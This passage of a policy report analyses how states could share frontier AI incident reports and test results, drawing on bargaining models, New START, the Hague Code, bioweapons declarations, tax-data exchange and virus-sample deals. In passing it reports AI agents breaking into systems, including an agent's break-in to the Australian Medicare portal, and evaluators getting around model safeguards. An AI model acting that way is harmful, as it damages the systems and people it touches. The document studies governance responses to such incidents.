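The same formula gives a rough test for whether to add a member. The tenth recipient raises the chance of a leak by about 1.7 percentage points. If a leak would do the sender 100 units of harm, sharing with that recipient has to bring the sender at least 1.7 units of benefit.

### When one agreement is cheaper than several

Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, model this choice from the position of a founder, a leading state that wants others to accept an obligation. The founder offers each state a benefit to make up for the cost of complying. Under a common agreement every member gets the same benefit, so it has to be large enough for the state with the highest cost. The other members get more than they need, an excess Thompson and Verdier call the "member surplus". Bilateral agreements avoid this surplus because the founder gives each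 state only what it needs. But the founder has to negotiate and maintain each agreement separately, which multiplies transaction costs.

Suppose a founder wants five states to report AI incidents. Complying would burden the states by 2, 2, 3, 3 and 10 units, and negotiating and running each agreement would burden the founder by 3 units.

| Design | Benefits the founder provides | Cost of agreements | Total |
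|---|---|---|---|
| One agreement for all five | 50 | 3 | 53 |
| Five bilateral agreements | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| One agreement for four states and a bilateral one for the fifth | 22 | 6 | 28 |
| One agreement for four states, with the fifth left out | 12 | 3 | 15 |

The mixed design is the cheapest way to include every state. Including the fifth state adds 13 units to the cost, so the founder does better without it if its reports are worth less than this added cost.

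Thompson and Verdier expect common agreements where transaction costs are high and the member surplus is low, and bilateral agreements where transaction costs are low and the surplus is high. Where both are high, they expect a mixture of the two and the most exclusion. They expect shared obligations to be shallow, because a founder gives up less by winning over a reluctant state with a side deal than by improving the offer to all.

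The discussion so far assumes that the founder knows what compliance costs each state. If the founder doesn't know, every state has a reason to claim a cost of 10. Five bilateral agreements would then come to 65 units, compared with 53 for a single agreement. The founder could instead offer all five states a common agreement worth 3 units to each. Four would accept, and the founder would learn from the fifth state's refusal that its cost was higher. Uncertainty about costs therefore favors common terms. This matters for AI because outsiders can't easily tell what a disclosure would cost a state.

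Thompson and Verdier compare their predictions with four areas of international law. Foreign investment rests mostly on bilateral treaties and human rights mostly on multilateral ones, while trade and climate policy combine common rules with terms for particular states. The predictions fit, but the test was easy to pass because Thompson and Verdier chose the cases to illustrate their argument and judged for themselves whether each cost was high or low.

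The model suggests different agreements for different kinds of frontier AI information. Agreeing on what counts as an incident is a small burden for every state, so one common text makes sense. Disclosing results for unreleased models would be a heavy burden for the US and China but no burden for a country without a frontier developer, so those results suit bilateral agreements or none. Incident alerts fall in between, which suggests a limited duty for all states, with fuller arrangements between particular states.

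Such agreements often offer information as a benefit of joining. If the most reluctant state will join only in return for test results on unreleased models, offering every member the same terms would also give those results to states that would have joined without them. This would add to the risk of leaks, which a founding state may mind more than the cost of providing extra money or equipment.

### A body that can keep secrets

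The leak figures apply only if every member receives the full item. An international body could instead keep the details and send its members only a warning.

Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, study states that have discovered someone breaking international rules. Disclosure can put pressure on the violator, but it can also help others adapt in ways that hurt the disclosing state. In 1962 the US published intelligence on Soviet missiles in Cuba and won a good deal of support. The following year the CIA's director circulated an assessment concluding that the disclosures had damaged American intelligence collection. In 1978 the US had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons program. Officials recognized that going public would help other states act, but kept the information to themselves.

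Carnegie and Carson argue that international organizations, which scholars usually value for spreading information, need to act as a "bank vault" for sensitive information. Using statistics, interviews and archives on nuclear weapons, trade, war crimes and foreign investment, they find that states disclose more to organizations that can protect what they receive. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) makes this case in detail for nuclear intelligence. A body with a good confidentiality system can analyze a secret report and act on it without exposing how the sender got it.

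Company secrets raise the same problem. When Brazil accused Canada in 1998 of illegally subsidizing its aircraft industry, Canada withheld much of the information that could have helped clear it. A government could be in a similar position if a developer in its country caused an AI incident, since the logs that show the incident was an accident may also show how the developer builds its agents.

If only a secretariat received the full report and 29 members got a short warning, the chance of the full report leaking would fall from 44% to 2%. That assumes the secretariat is as secure as a typical government, but a store of many countries' secrets would attract more spies than most targets. The secretariat would also need staff who understood the reports, or it could do little more than store them.

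Carnegie and Carson also see a problem with fairness. States choose what to deposit, so a powerful one could report its rivals' failures and not its friends'. Members who can't see the evidence have to trust the secretariat's reading of it. Most of the research concerns evidence that states share against others or in their own defense, so it is a weaker guide to whether a government would hand over damaging facts about its own models.

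### The network of AI institutes

The existing body closest to the subject is the network of AI institutes. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with nine countries and the European Commission as members. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) lists research, testing, guidance and inclusion as priorities, and qualifies each one with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Members "plan" to share their most relevant research results, and their work on testing "may include" sharing the results of domestic evaluations, so a member could share nothing without breaking a commitment.

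In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as part of a sharper focus on the science of testing, and announces that Britain will coordinate the network. This narrower purpose makes it easier for governments with different views on regulation to remain members, but moves the network further from exchanging warnings about particular models.

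UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points the members agreed on at the time, such as reporting uncertainty and testing in several languages. It also lists five open questions, including what information evaluators should share.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). For automatically graded evaluations, it advises independent testers to define what they want to measure before they start, check a sample of the automated grades against human judgments, and record every change they make to get the best performance from a model. Testers can keep scoring rules identical for all models but may need to adapt the prompts, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model can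 do.

The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, attempts to defeat safeguards, tests of agents, or studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. These omissions include much of what another government would most want to know about a dangerous model. According to AISI, the members' next guidance will pay particular attention to agents. Shared methods are still useful because they will make it easier to compare scores that governments exchange later, and the network's joint tests have already exposed differences in grading.

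The Canadian institute would let members share more sensitive material. In its contribution to the network's series of posts, ISED suggests that evaluators could securely send the developer, or government bodies such as the network's members, details of how they got around a model's safeguards. This would be an exchange of secrets, but the suggestion does not require anyone to share them.

### The G7 and the United Nations

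The questions in the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework are more specific than the network's, but they are addressed to companies. The OECD opened the framework in February 2025. Developers that volunteer answer a common questionnaire about how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. G7 governments don't have to disclose anything. Readers can compare an American developer's answers with a Japanese developer's, but a company is unlikely to describe an unrepaired flaw in a public document.

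The UN General Assembly created two bodies in 2025, and neither can require a state to supply information. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments and others discuss policy. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of experts who assess the evidence, so it depends on what others publish or volunteer. The panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, and Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged outside experts, including those at frontier laboratories and safety institutes, to engage with it (Asianet Newsable, 2026).

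Two days later, several speakers at a high-level Security Council meeting asked for more. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman wanted fast incident reporting and secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could share new weaknesses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security.

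Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, suggested mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the records of everything an agent did. His company would have learned a great deal from traces of the July break-in, but like any detailed report of a break-in, they could also help other attackers. If dozens of governments are to benefit from traces, a body with secure storage should hold the originals and distribute the signs that others can use to recognize an attack.

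### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization has more members than the network of institutes, and very different ones. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, two weeks after the founding ceremony. That brings the total to at least 34.

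The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) reports that the organization's objectives include wider access to AI technologies and services. It is unclear whether members will have to disclose anything. A state can pursue these aims by accepting training or equipment without reporting any incidents.

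The founding agreement could still matter for disclosure, because a permanent organization can add reporting duties later. The organization could also reach countries outside the network of institutes. The main obstacle is its association with China. Xiao writes that some in Washington see it as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group focused on AI supply chains. The US is unlikely to give sensitive reports to a body based in Shanghai, and China would have similar doubts about one in Washington.

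### The Call for Control

The most explicit demand for shared reporting comes from a group of mostly small and middle-sized countries. In September 2026 Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

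Asianet Newsable lists endorsements from leaders or senior officials of 18 further countries:

- in Europe, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain
- elsewhere, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates

The president of the European Commission also endorsed it, which brings the total to 21 leaders, including the two organizers. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) gives the number as "over 20", so the list is probably close to complete. The list does not include the US or China, which produce most frontier models, or Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, India or Russia. It includes only four of the nine countries in the network of AI institutes.

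Endorsing the call creates no duty to disclose. The institution it proposes would need such a duty, because it could convene states over a crossed threshold only if a government or developer reported the crossing. The governments best placed to report it are not among the endorsers.

| Body or declaration | Who takes part | What a member state must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Nothing; members share results "as appropriate" |
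| G7 Hiroshima framework | Companies that volunteer | Nothing; companies answer a public questionnaire |
| UN scientific panel | Individual experts | Nothing |
| UN Global Dialogue | Governments and other participants | Nothing |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | At least 34 signatories, including China and Russia | No duty publicly confirmed |
| Call for Control | 20 countries and the Commission's president | Nothing yet; it calls for shared incident reporting |

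### From two parties to many

If large groups agree only on weak terms, two states could write stronger ones and let others join later. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has drafted a far more drastic agreement that would grow in this way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting development toward AI much smarter than people. The US and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit other states with significant power or influence over AI. The wider coalition would include as many countries as possible.

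Scher and colleagues want only a few parties to control amendments so that the rules can change quickly. For example, better algorithms could make their draft's ban on training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations too loose. They also argue that an agreement between the US and China alone would not be enough. They estimate that a halt nobody enforced elsewhere would last only until the next country caught up, probably in a couple of years. They would attract other countries with security benefits and access to computing infrastructure, and use sanctions where that failed. They concede that governments lack the political will for such an agreement and that its inspections could leak sensitive information.

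An exchange of information would need no ban on training, so it could start with much less. Xiao proposes that American and Chinese agencies first name emergency contact points, which could develop into a fuller crisis mechanism. Standard forms would make it possible to extend such a channel to others:

1. The US and China agree on one form for incident alerts and another for threshold notices, and use both for a trial period.
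2. They publish the blank forms and the conditions for joining, such as a staffed contact point, the legal power to make developers report, and rules for protecting what arrives.
3. A state that meets the conditions joins the incident exchange without reopening the text.
4. Threshold notices stay between the first two until they agree to admit another state with frontier developers.

With this method, ten states would need one negotiation and eight accessions instead of 45 agreements. States that would find compliance unusually burdensome could get side deals. Verdier argues that the superpowers could build the nuclear nonproliferation regime in much this way. In Verdier's account, the treaty's terms were enough for countries that found compliance easy, while others faced a mix of threats and rewards.

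The main objection is that the first two states would write the forms to suit themselves. In Thompson and Verdier's model, the founder makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, and the other states can't organize a joint reply. American and Chinese negotiators might define an incident as a break-in to critical infrastructure, since that is what they fear from each other. The form would then not cover a medical chatbot that gives dangerous advice in Swahili, which might matter more to Kenya. Once ten countries had written their reporting laws around the form, it would be hard to change. Either founder could also block changes, so the flexibility that Scher and colleagues want would belong mainly to the United States and China.

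A review date would weaken this lock-in. The incident form could lapse after two years unless two-thirds of all members voted to renew or amend it, with each member having one vote regardless of when it joined. The two founders could keep a veto over threshold notices, because those reveal mostly their own secrets. The founders might reject even this limited sharing of control, given Washington's opposition to global governance of AI.

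The governments behind the Call for Control could draft an incident form now and test it among themselves, without waiting for an offer from the US and China. If the US and China then offered a narrower text, these governments could jointly propose their tested one. Until the main developers' governments joined, though, the reports would contain mostly what victims could observe.

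## How much agreements disclosed in other fields

No agreement on frontier AI has run long enough to show whether states disclose more under bilateral agreements than under multilateral ones. Governments have tried both kinds for information about missiles, biological research, bank accounts and flu viruses, in some cases for decades. These agreements differ in depth (how detailed the information is), breadth (how many states supply it), durability (how long they keep supplying it) and how easy they are to evade.

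### New START

The most detailed exchange was between two rivals, the US and Russia. Under New START, which took effect in February 2011, each could deploy up to 1,550 strategic nuclear warheads. They gave each other updated data twice a year and exchanged lists of how many warheads each missile carried. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, an inspector could then choose one missile at short notice and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. These inspections partly solved the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, because they confirmed the number of warheads while keeping more sensitive facts secret.

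The *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) reports that each side could make 18 inspections a year and that both used all 18 in 2011. By early 2021 the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 21,727 notices about the movement and activities of their launchers, or about six notices a day for ten years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. The inspection total equals about nine years at the maximum rate, so both governments used almost every visit the treaty allowed until they paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic.

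The inspections never resumed. Russia blocked them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. It then stopped sending notices, data updates and telemetry (measurements from missile test flights), according to the U.S. State Department (2025). Because each side had shared data in return for the other's, the United States responded by withholding the same kinds of information, although it offered to reverse this if Russia complied again.

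The US then had to rely on satellites and other intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American assessment that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. With the lists and inspections, American officials could have been more certain.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep observing the treaty's main limits informally, but the US did not respond (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). In November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps toward limiting arsenals or managing the risks (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

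Russia and the United States kept one kind of disclosure after the breakdown. The Russian state news agency TASS reports that in June 2023 they agreed to keep telling each other about missile launches and major exercises of their strategic forces. A separate agreement from 1988 also covers launch notices. These notices reveal little and protect the sender as well, because the other side could mistake an unannounced test for an attack.

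### The Hague Code of Conduct

Many more states exchange launch notices under the Hague Code of Conduct, a politically binding arrangement from 2002. Members promise to give notice before launching a ballistic missile or space rocket, and to file a yearly declaration, which they upload to a platform run by Austria, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium. The declaration outlines the state's missile policies and gives the number and general class of missiles it launched. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted 144 members in February 2020.

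The Code requires much less detail than New START. In its declaration, the US tells other members roughly what it launched the previous year, but not how many warheads sit on a particular missile. The Code also has no on-site inspections to check the declarations.

It has lasted longer, though. Its members held their 25th annual meeting in May 2026, three months after New START expired. If one member stops sending notices, the others lose its information but can keep exchanging their own.

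The larger gap is that China, North Korea, Iran and Pakistan have not joined. China sometimes notifies particular countries of a test. Australia, Japan and New Zealand confirmed that they had received prior notice of one test, but the US State Department complained that the notice came only a few hours ahead and with too little detail. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* describes the American response. In August 2026 the US and forty other countries called on all relevant countries to join arrangements for advance notice.

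### Declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

The 189 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have promised never to develop or keep biological weapons. In 1986 they agreed to exchange yearly reports, which now cover laboratories, biodefense programs, unusual outbreaks, past weapons programs, relevant laws and vaccine plants (BWC Implementation Support Unit, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, 2025). Parties disagree about whether the reports are compulsory. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024), find that no more than half of the parties filed one in any year before 2021.

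Participation has improved. A record 113 states reported in 2024, about 60% of the parties at the time. Daniel Feakes, who heads the convention's small support unit, gave more detail to a meeting in August 2025, recorded in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025):

- 67 states had met that year's April deadline, and 102 had reported by mid-August.
- 63 had reported in every one of the past six years, and 35 had never reported.
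- 35% of that year's reports were public, while only other parties could read the remaining 65%.

Outsiders could therefore read current reports from about one party in five. Governments can read all the reports but often don't. At a workshop for national officials who handle the convention, about 60 answered a survey. Only 7% said they regularly looked at other countries' reports, while 59% said they hardly ever or never did. The sample wasn't representative, but these officials had the most reason to read the reports.

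Some states struggle to collect the information. Feakes said that many national officials have no legal power to demand it from other bodies in their own country. An AI agreement could easily face the same problem, since most of the information belongs to companies. More detailed forms might also lower participation, as CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) points out, but simpler ones would give readers less information.

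Even a complete report would not prove that a state was complying with the Biological Weapons Convention, because the reports have too little detail and nobody inspects the laboratories. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the program. It also notes that the US rejected a proposed verification method, partly to protect proprietary information.

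The reporting forms have barely changed since 1991, although biology has changed enormously. The parties can change the forms only by consensus. In August 2026 they were still arguing over how to handle proposals for new reporting requirements, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that Russia's objections to how observers take part had already limited the parties' annual meetings to procedural matters since 2022. AI changes faster than biology, so a form that nobody could update would soon miss the systems that mattered most.

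A large group of states has accepted more disclosure about chemical activities. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, and those with relevant chemical activities must declare them every year. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can send inspectors to any member. By the deadline of 31 March 2026, 72 states had filed their yearly declarations on past activities, including six that reported nothing to declare (OPCW, 2026). Many members have no relevant industry, so 72 out of 193 is not a compliance rate. Inspections did not stop every violation. Syria used chemical weapons, and the other members suspended some of its rights.

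### Bank accounts

Tax treaties offer better evidence than arms control because economists can measure how people responded. In April 2009 the G20 governments pressed tax havens, under threat of sanctions, to sign at least 12 treaties each to exchange tax information. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of that year. Most were bilateral and provided information only on request, so a tax office had to name a taxpayer and explain its suspicion first.

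In *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, Johannesen and Zucman (2014) tested what the treaties achieved, using Bank for International Settlements figures on how much money residents of each country held in each haven's banks. They compared pairs of countries that had signed a treaty with pairs that had not, before and after the signing. They estimated that a treaty between France and Switzerland, for example, would reduce French deposits in Switzerland by about 11%.

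Evaders brought little of this money home. Most did not react, and those who did mainly moved their deposits to havens that had no treaty with their own country. The total held in havens stayed about the same, but the havens that had signed the fewest treaties gained business. Even if a country has treaties with nine havens out of ten, its tax evaders can move their deposits to the tenth.

Governments then tried a common system, the Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD published in 2014. Each year, banks identify accounts that belong to residents of other countries and report them to their own country's tax office. That office sends the data to the account holder's country of residence without waiting for a request. Exchanges began in 2017, and more than 100 jurisdictions now take part. In 2022 they exchanged data on over 123 million accounts holding about €12 trillion, according to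 the OECD.

Most governments join the standard through one multilateral agreement with a common text, but each chooses the partners to which it is willing to send data. Two governments begin an exchange only when they have listed each other as partners and have suitable rules on confidentiality.

Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross-border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, used the same kind of banking data to estimate that the standard reduced the deposits that foreigners held in havens by 11.5%. O'Reilly, Parra Ramirez and Stemmer (2019), in *Exchange of information and bank deposits in international financial centres*, put the average fall at 22%. Both papers cover only the first years, and deposits don't measure evasion directly, since some account holders may have started to declare their money and left it where it was.

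The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* tries to measure evasion itself. It estimates that households still hold wealth worth about a tenth of world output in tax havens, but that only about a quarter of this wealth now escapes tax, down from most of it a decade earlier. The estimate is uncertain, but the estimated drop is much larger than the change that followed the 2009 treaties.

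The remaining gaps resemble those of the older treaties. The United States has not joined the standard, and Casi and colleagues find signs that money moved there. The standard also left out real estate. *Will We Ever Be Able to Track Offshore Wealth?* (Bomare and Le Guern Herry, 2022) estimates that about a quarter of the money that left havens in response to the standard went into property.

The number of parties doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the Common Reporting Standard also works automatically, whereas the treaties of 2009 mostly required a request about a named suspect. Automatic exchange doesn't need a multilateral agreement. FATCA, an American law from 2010, puts a 30% tax on certain payments from the US to foreign banks that don't report their American clients, a threat few other states could make. The US government then negotiated separate agreements with more than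 100 governments, and it usually gives them less data than it gets.

### Virus samples

States that supply biological samples often want more than samples in return. In early 2007 Indonesia, one of the countries hit hardest by H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending virus samples to the World Health Organization (WHO). Its government had learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and had no assurance that Indonesians would get the vaccine in a pandemic.

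WHO members settled the dispute in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Laboratories send flu viruses with pandemic potential to WHO's network under a standard contract. Vaccine makers that receive material from the network also sign contracts, in which they typically promise to donate or reserve part of their production during a pandemic. WHO has secured about a tenth of future pandemic flu vaccine through these contracts. Companies that use the network also contribute a combined $28 million a year.

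The framework does not cover other diseases and cannot force a government to send a sample promptly. In 2018 The New York Times reported that China had withheld samples of H7N9, another bird flu, from the US for more than a year despite repeated requests.

The WHO pandemic agreement, which the organization's members adopted in May 2025, would extend the bargain to other pathogens. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would offer WHO rapid access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they produced them, at least half of it as a donation. But governments left the detailed rules on pathogen access to an annex, with a deadline of May 2026, and the agreement can't open for signature until they adopt the annex. The exchange of samples for medicines was the hardest part to settle, even among states that wanted an agreement.

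The United States left WHO in January 2026 and has sought samples through bilateral health agreements instead. Kenya signed the first agreement in December 2025, with up to $1.6 billion in American funding over five years. Under drafts that the press obtained, partner governments would send specimens and genetic data within days of detecting a dangerous pathogen. This duty could last 25 years, much longer than the funding. As written, the draft terms require faster sharing and are stricter than the WHO flu framework.

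The agreements soon met resistance. A Kenyan court suspended the transfer of health data within days of the signing. In February 2026 Zimbabwe withdrew from talks on a $367 million agreement, complaining that it would have to supply samples without any guarantee of access to the resulting medicines. Indonesia had made nearly the same complaint 19 years earlier. It is too early to say whether the governments that did sign will send more samples than they would have sent to WHO.

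### What the form explains

| Agreement | Depth | Breadth | Durability | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START | Warheads on individual missiles, with inspections | 2 states | 9 years of inspections, 12 of data; expired after 15 | Hard while inspections ran |
| Hague Code | Launch notices and a yearly outline | 144 states by 2020 | Since 2002 | Stay outside, or send a late or vague notice |
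| Biological weapons declarations | Yearly forms on laboratories, outbreaks and vaccine plants | 113 of 187 parties in 2024 | Since 1987 | File nothing, or leave things out |
| Tax treaties of 2009 | Answers about named suspects | 2 governments each | Common Reporting Standard has largely overtaken them | Move money to a haven without a treaty |
| Common Reporting Standard | Yearly data on all covered accounts | Over 100 jurisdictions | Since 2017 | Use the US or buy property |
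| WHO flu framework | Physical virus samples | WHO members | Since 2011 | Delay the samples |
| US health agreements | Specimens and genetic data within days, in drafts | 2 governments each | Too new to judge | Refuse to sign |

Of the agreements in the table, New START had the deepest disclosure and the fewest parties, but the depth may be due more to the two states than to the bilateral form. States choose the form of an agreement partly by how much they already trust each other and how sensitive the information is. Two governments that are ready to reveal a lot may prefer to do so privately, and might have revealed as much under another form.

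The US and Russia belonged to both missile agreements, which covered some of the same weapons, so comparing the two gives a rough test of what affects disclosure. For over a decade, both governments disclosed far more under New START than under the Code. Their trust in each other was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Part of the explanation is that New START was bilateral, while anything a member uploads to the Code's platform reaches more than a hundred other governments. The agreements also had different purposes. New START set limits that each side needed warhead numbers to check, while the Code sets no limits.

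New START also shows that disclosure between two parties depends on their relationship. The treaty still had the same parties and text in 2023, but Russia and the US went from several notices a day to very few after their relations collapsed. Bilateral talks between the US and China also produced almost no disclosure. The two countries last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and the Arms Control Association reports that Beijing did not follow up because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

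A large membership does not rule out deep disclosure either, as the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Common Reporting Standard show. Both impose legal duties and specify what members must report. The biological weapons declarations lack a clear duty, and the Hague Code is only politically binding. Across these cases, the depth of disclosure seems to depend less on the number of parties than on whether members have a firm duty and whether someone can detect or punish a failure. Seven agreements are too few to separate these causes properly, and governments did not choose the form of each agreement at random.

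The number of parties more directly affects how durable an agreement is and how easily people can evade it. One government can end a bilateral exchange by stopping its own reports, however well the agreement is written, whereas the Hague Code could lose a member and continue. A set of bilateral agreements also leaves some places uncovered, which matters greatly when the people being monitored can move, as tax evaders did, but much less for fixed objects such as missile silos.

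### Which case resembles which AI information

Notices about dangerous capabilities in unreleased models most closely resemble disclosures under New START, because each rival would send them only if the other did. A tester who sees what a model can do without seeing its weights is much like an inspector who counts covered warheads. But American satellites could still watch Russian launchers after the inspections stopped, and nothing comparable can show what an unreleased model can do. If an AI exchange broke down, each side would have much poorer estimates of the other's models.

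Incident alerts resemble launch notices, since governments use both to tell each other that what they see is not an attack. Russia and the United States kept their launch notices when they gave up almost all other disclosures, which is the best evidence here that rivals can keep an alert channel open through a serious dispute. The record supports a limited duty for all states, with a fuller arrangement between the US and China.

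Definitions, testing standards and descriptions of national oversight are more like the biological weapons declarations. States can share them widely, but perhaps few governments will read them. An AI agreement could avoid some of this waste by paying a few people to compare the reports and ask states about gaps, which nobody has a mandate to do for the biological weapons declarations.

Information on criminal misuse resembles tax data in that offenders can move to a country that no agreement covers. Wide membership would reduce that problem, but open-weight models would remain a gap, as property did under the Common Reporting Standard. That standard also lets each government choose which others receive its data, which would suit personal data because it isn't safe with every government.

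The raw evidence of an AI incident, such as an agent's traces or the prompts that got past a model's safeguards, is closely comparable to virus samples. The country where the harm occurred may hold this evidence, while a company abroad has the means to use it to develop a fix. If an agent damages a Kenyan hospital's computers, Kenya could reasonably refuse to share the records until the developer promises to share the fix and the findings. Negotiators should write that promise into the agreement from the start, since WHO's members took four years to agree on terms both sides could accept after Indonesia withheld its virus samples.

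## Writing the agreement

Drafters should choose the legal form of an agreement before writing any clauses, because the form affects how soon the parties can start sharing information and how easily they can change the agreement later. Governments have used treaties, memorandums of understanding, arrangements between institutes and joint statements for AI.

### Legal form

Treaties are slow to take effect. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) describes as the first binding international AI treaty, opened for signature in September 2024. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed 21 signatories, including the US, the UK, Canada and Japan, but only the European Union had ratified it. The convention takes effect three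 to four months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. Even if the four remaining ratifications it needs came in mid-December 2026, it would not take effect until April 2027.

Signing a treaty has some legal effect even before ratification. Portfolio.hu's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains that signatories must already avoid steps that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but a government could probably meet that standard while sharing no information. Signing also improves a government's reputation without forcing it to change much at home, while ratification may require a vote in parliament and new domestic laws.

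A memorandum of understanding is much quicker. The UK and the US signed theirs on 1 April 2024, five months after the Bletchley Park summit, and British ministers told Parliament 15 days later, as UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024) records. In the text, published in the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI*, the two countries' AI safety institutes say only that they "intend to" share information "across the breadth of their activities", so neither would break a legal duty by withholding information.

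Some arrangements cover only the AI institutes, which can't promise to share information that belongs to the police, the cyber agency or a company. In May 2026, ministers signed a memorandum between the British and Australian institutes. It covers frontier AI capabilities, evaluation practice and research findings, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's announcement, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, which doesn't mention incident alerts. Less than a month later, an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal. There is no sign that the British institute knew, but if it had, the announced terms would not clearly have required it to warn anyone.

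Two states can also make a binding agreement that takes effect on signature, if their constitutions allow it. The US and the Soviet Union signed one in 1988 to notify each other of missile launches. This form would suit an incident channel between the US and China, because the duties are narrow and both governments want the channel soon. Whatever the form, each party needs a law or contract that requires its developers to report, since an agreement between states usually doesn't bind companies directly.

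### The San Francisco Declaration

A joint statement is often the easiest form to agree on, and the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 shows how little one may require. The US signed it with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the UK. All ten belong to Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains. Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* reports that they acted with China in mind.

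Under the text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the participants should protect "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" together. Sensitive technologies include software, materials and knowledge that could give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes the ports, power supplies, communications networks and digital platforms on which AI supply chains depend.

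The participants also resolved to set up working groups. The US State Department proposed five, on the following subjects:

- policies that favor innovation
- the use of AI in key sectors
- cooperation on supply chains
- "safe harbors" and supply chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

The declaration does not require participants to report incidents or test results. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes it as political cooperation without treaty-like obligations. The group on security and resilience would be the natural place to draft an information exchange. The draft would have to address the declaration's concern about "unauthorized transfer" of sensitive knowledge, which could easily include results for unreleased models. A clause stating that transfers under the exchange are authorized would make clear that participants may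 share such results.

Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics object that Pax Silica is non-binding and leaves out Canada and Mexico.

### Two routes between Britain and Canada

Canada and Britain renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), sensitive reporting will go through "appropriate Five Eyes channels", meaning the intelligence links among the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The two governments will also regularly exchange information on frontier AI capabilities, emerging risks, evaluation methods and good practice, and will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

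This division saves a lot of drafting. The Five Eyes countries already have secure links, cleared staff and rules for secret documents, so Britain and Canada don't have to create new ones for AI. Testers can discuss ordinary methods without treating every conversation as secret.

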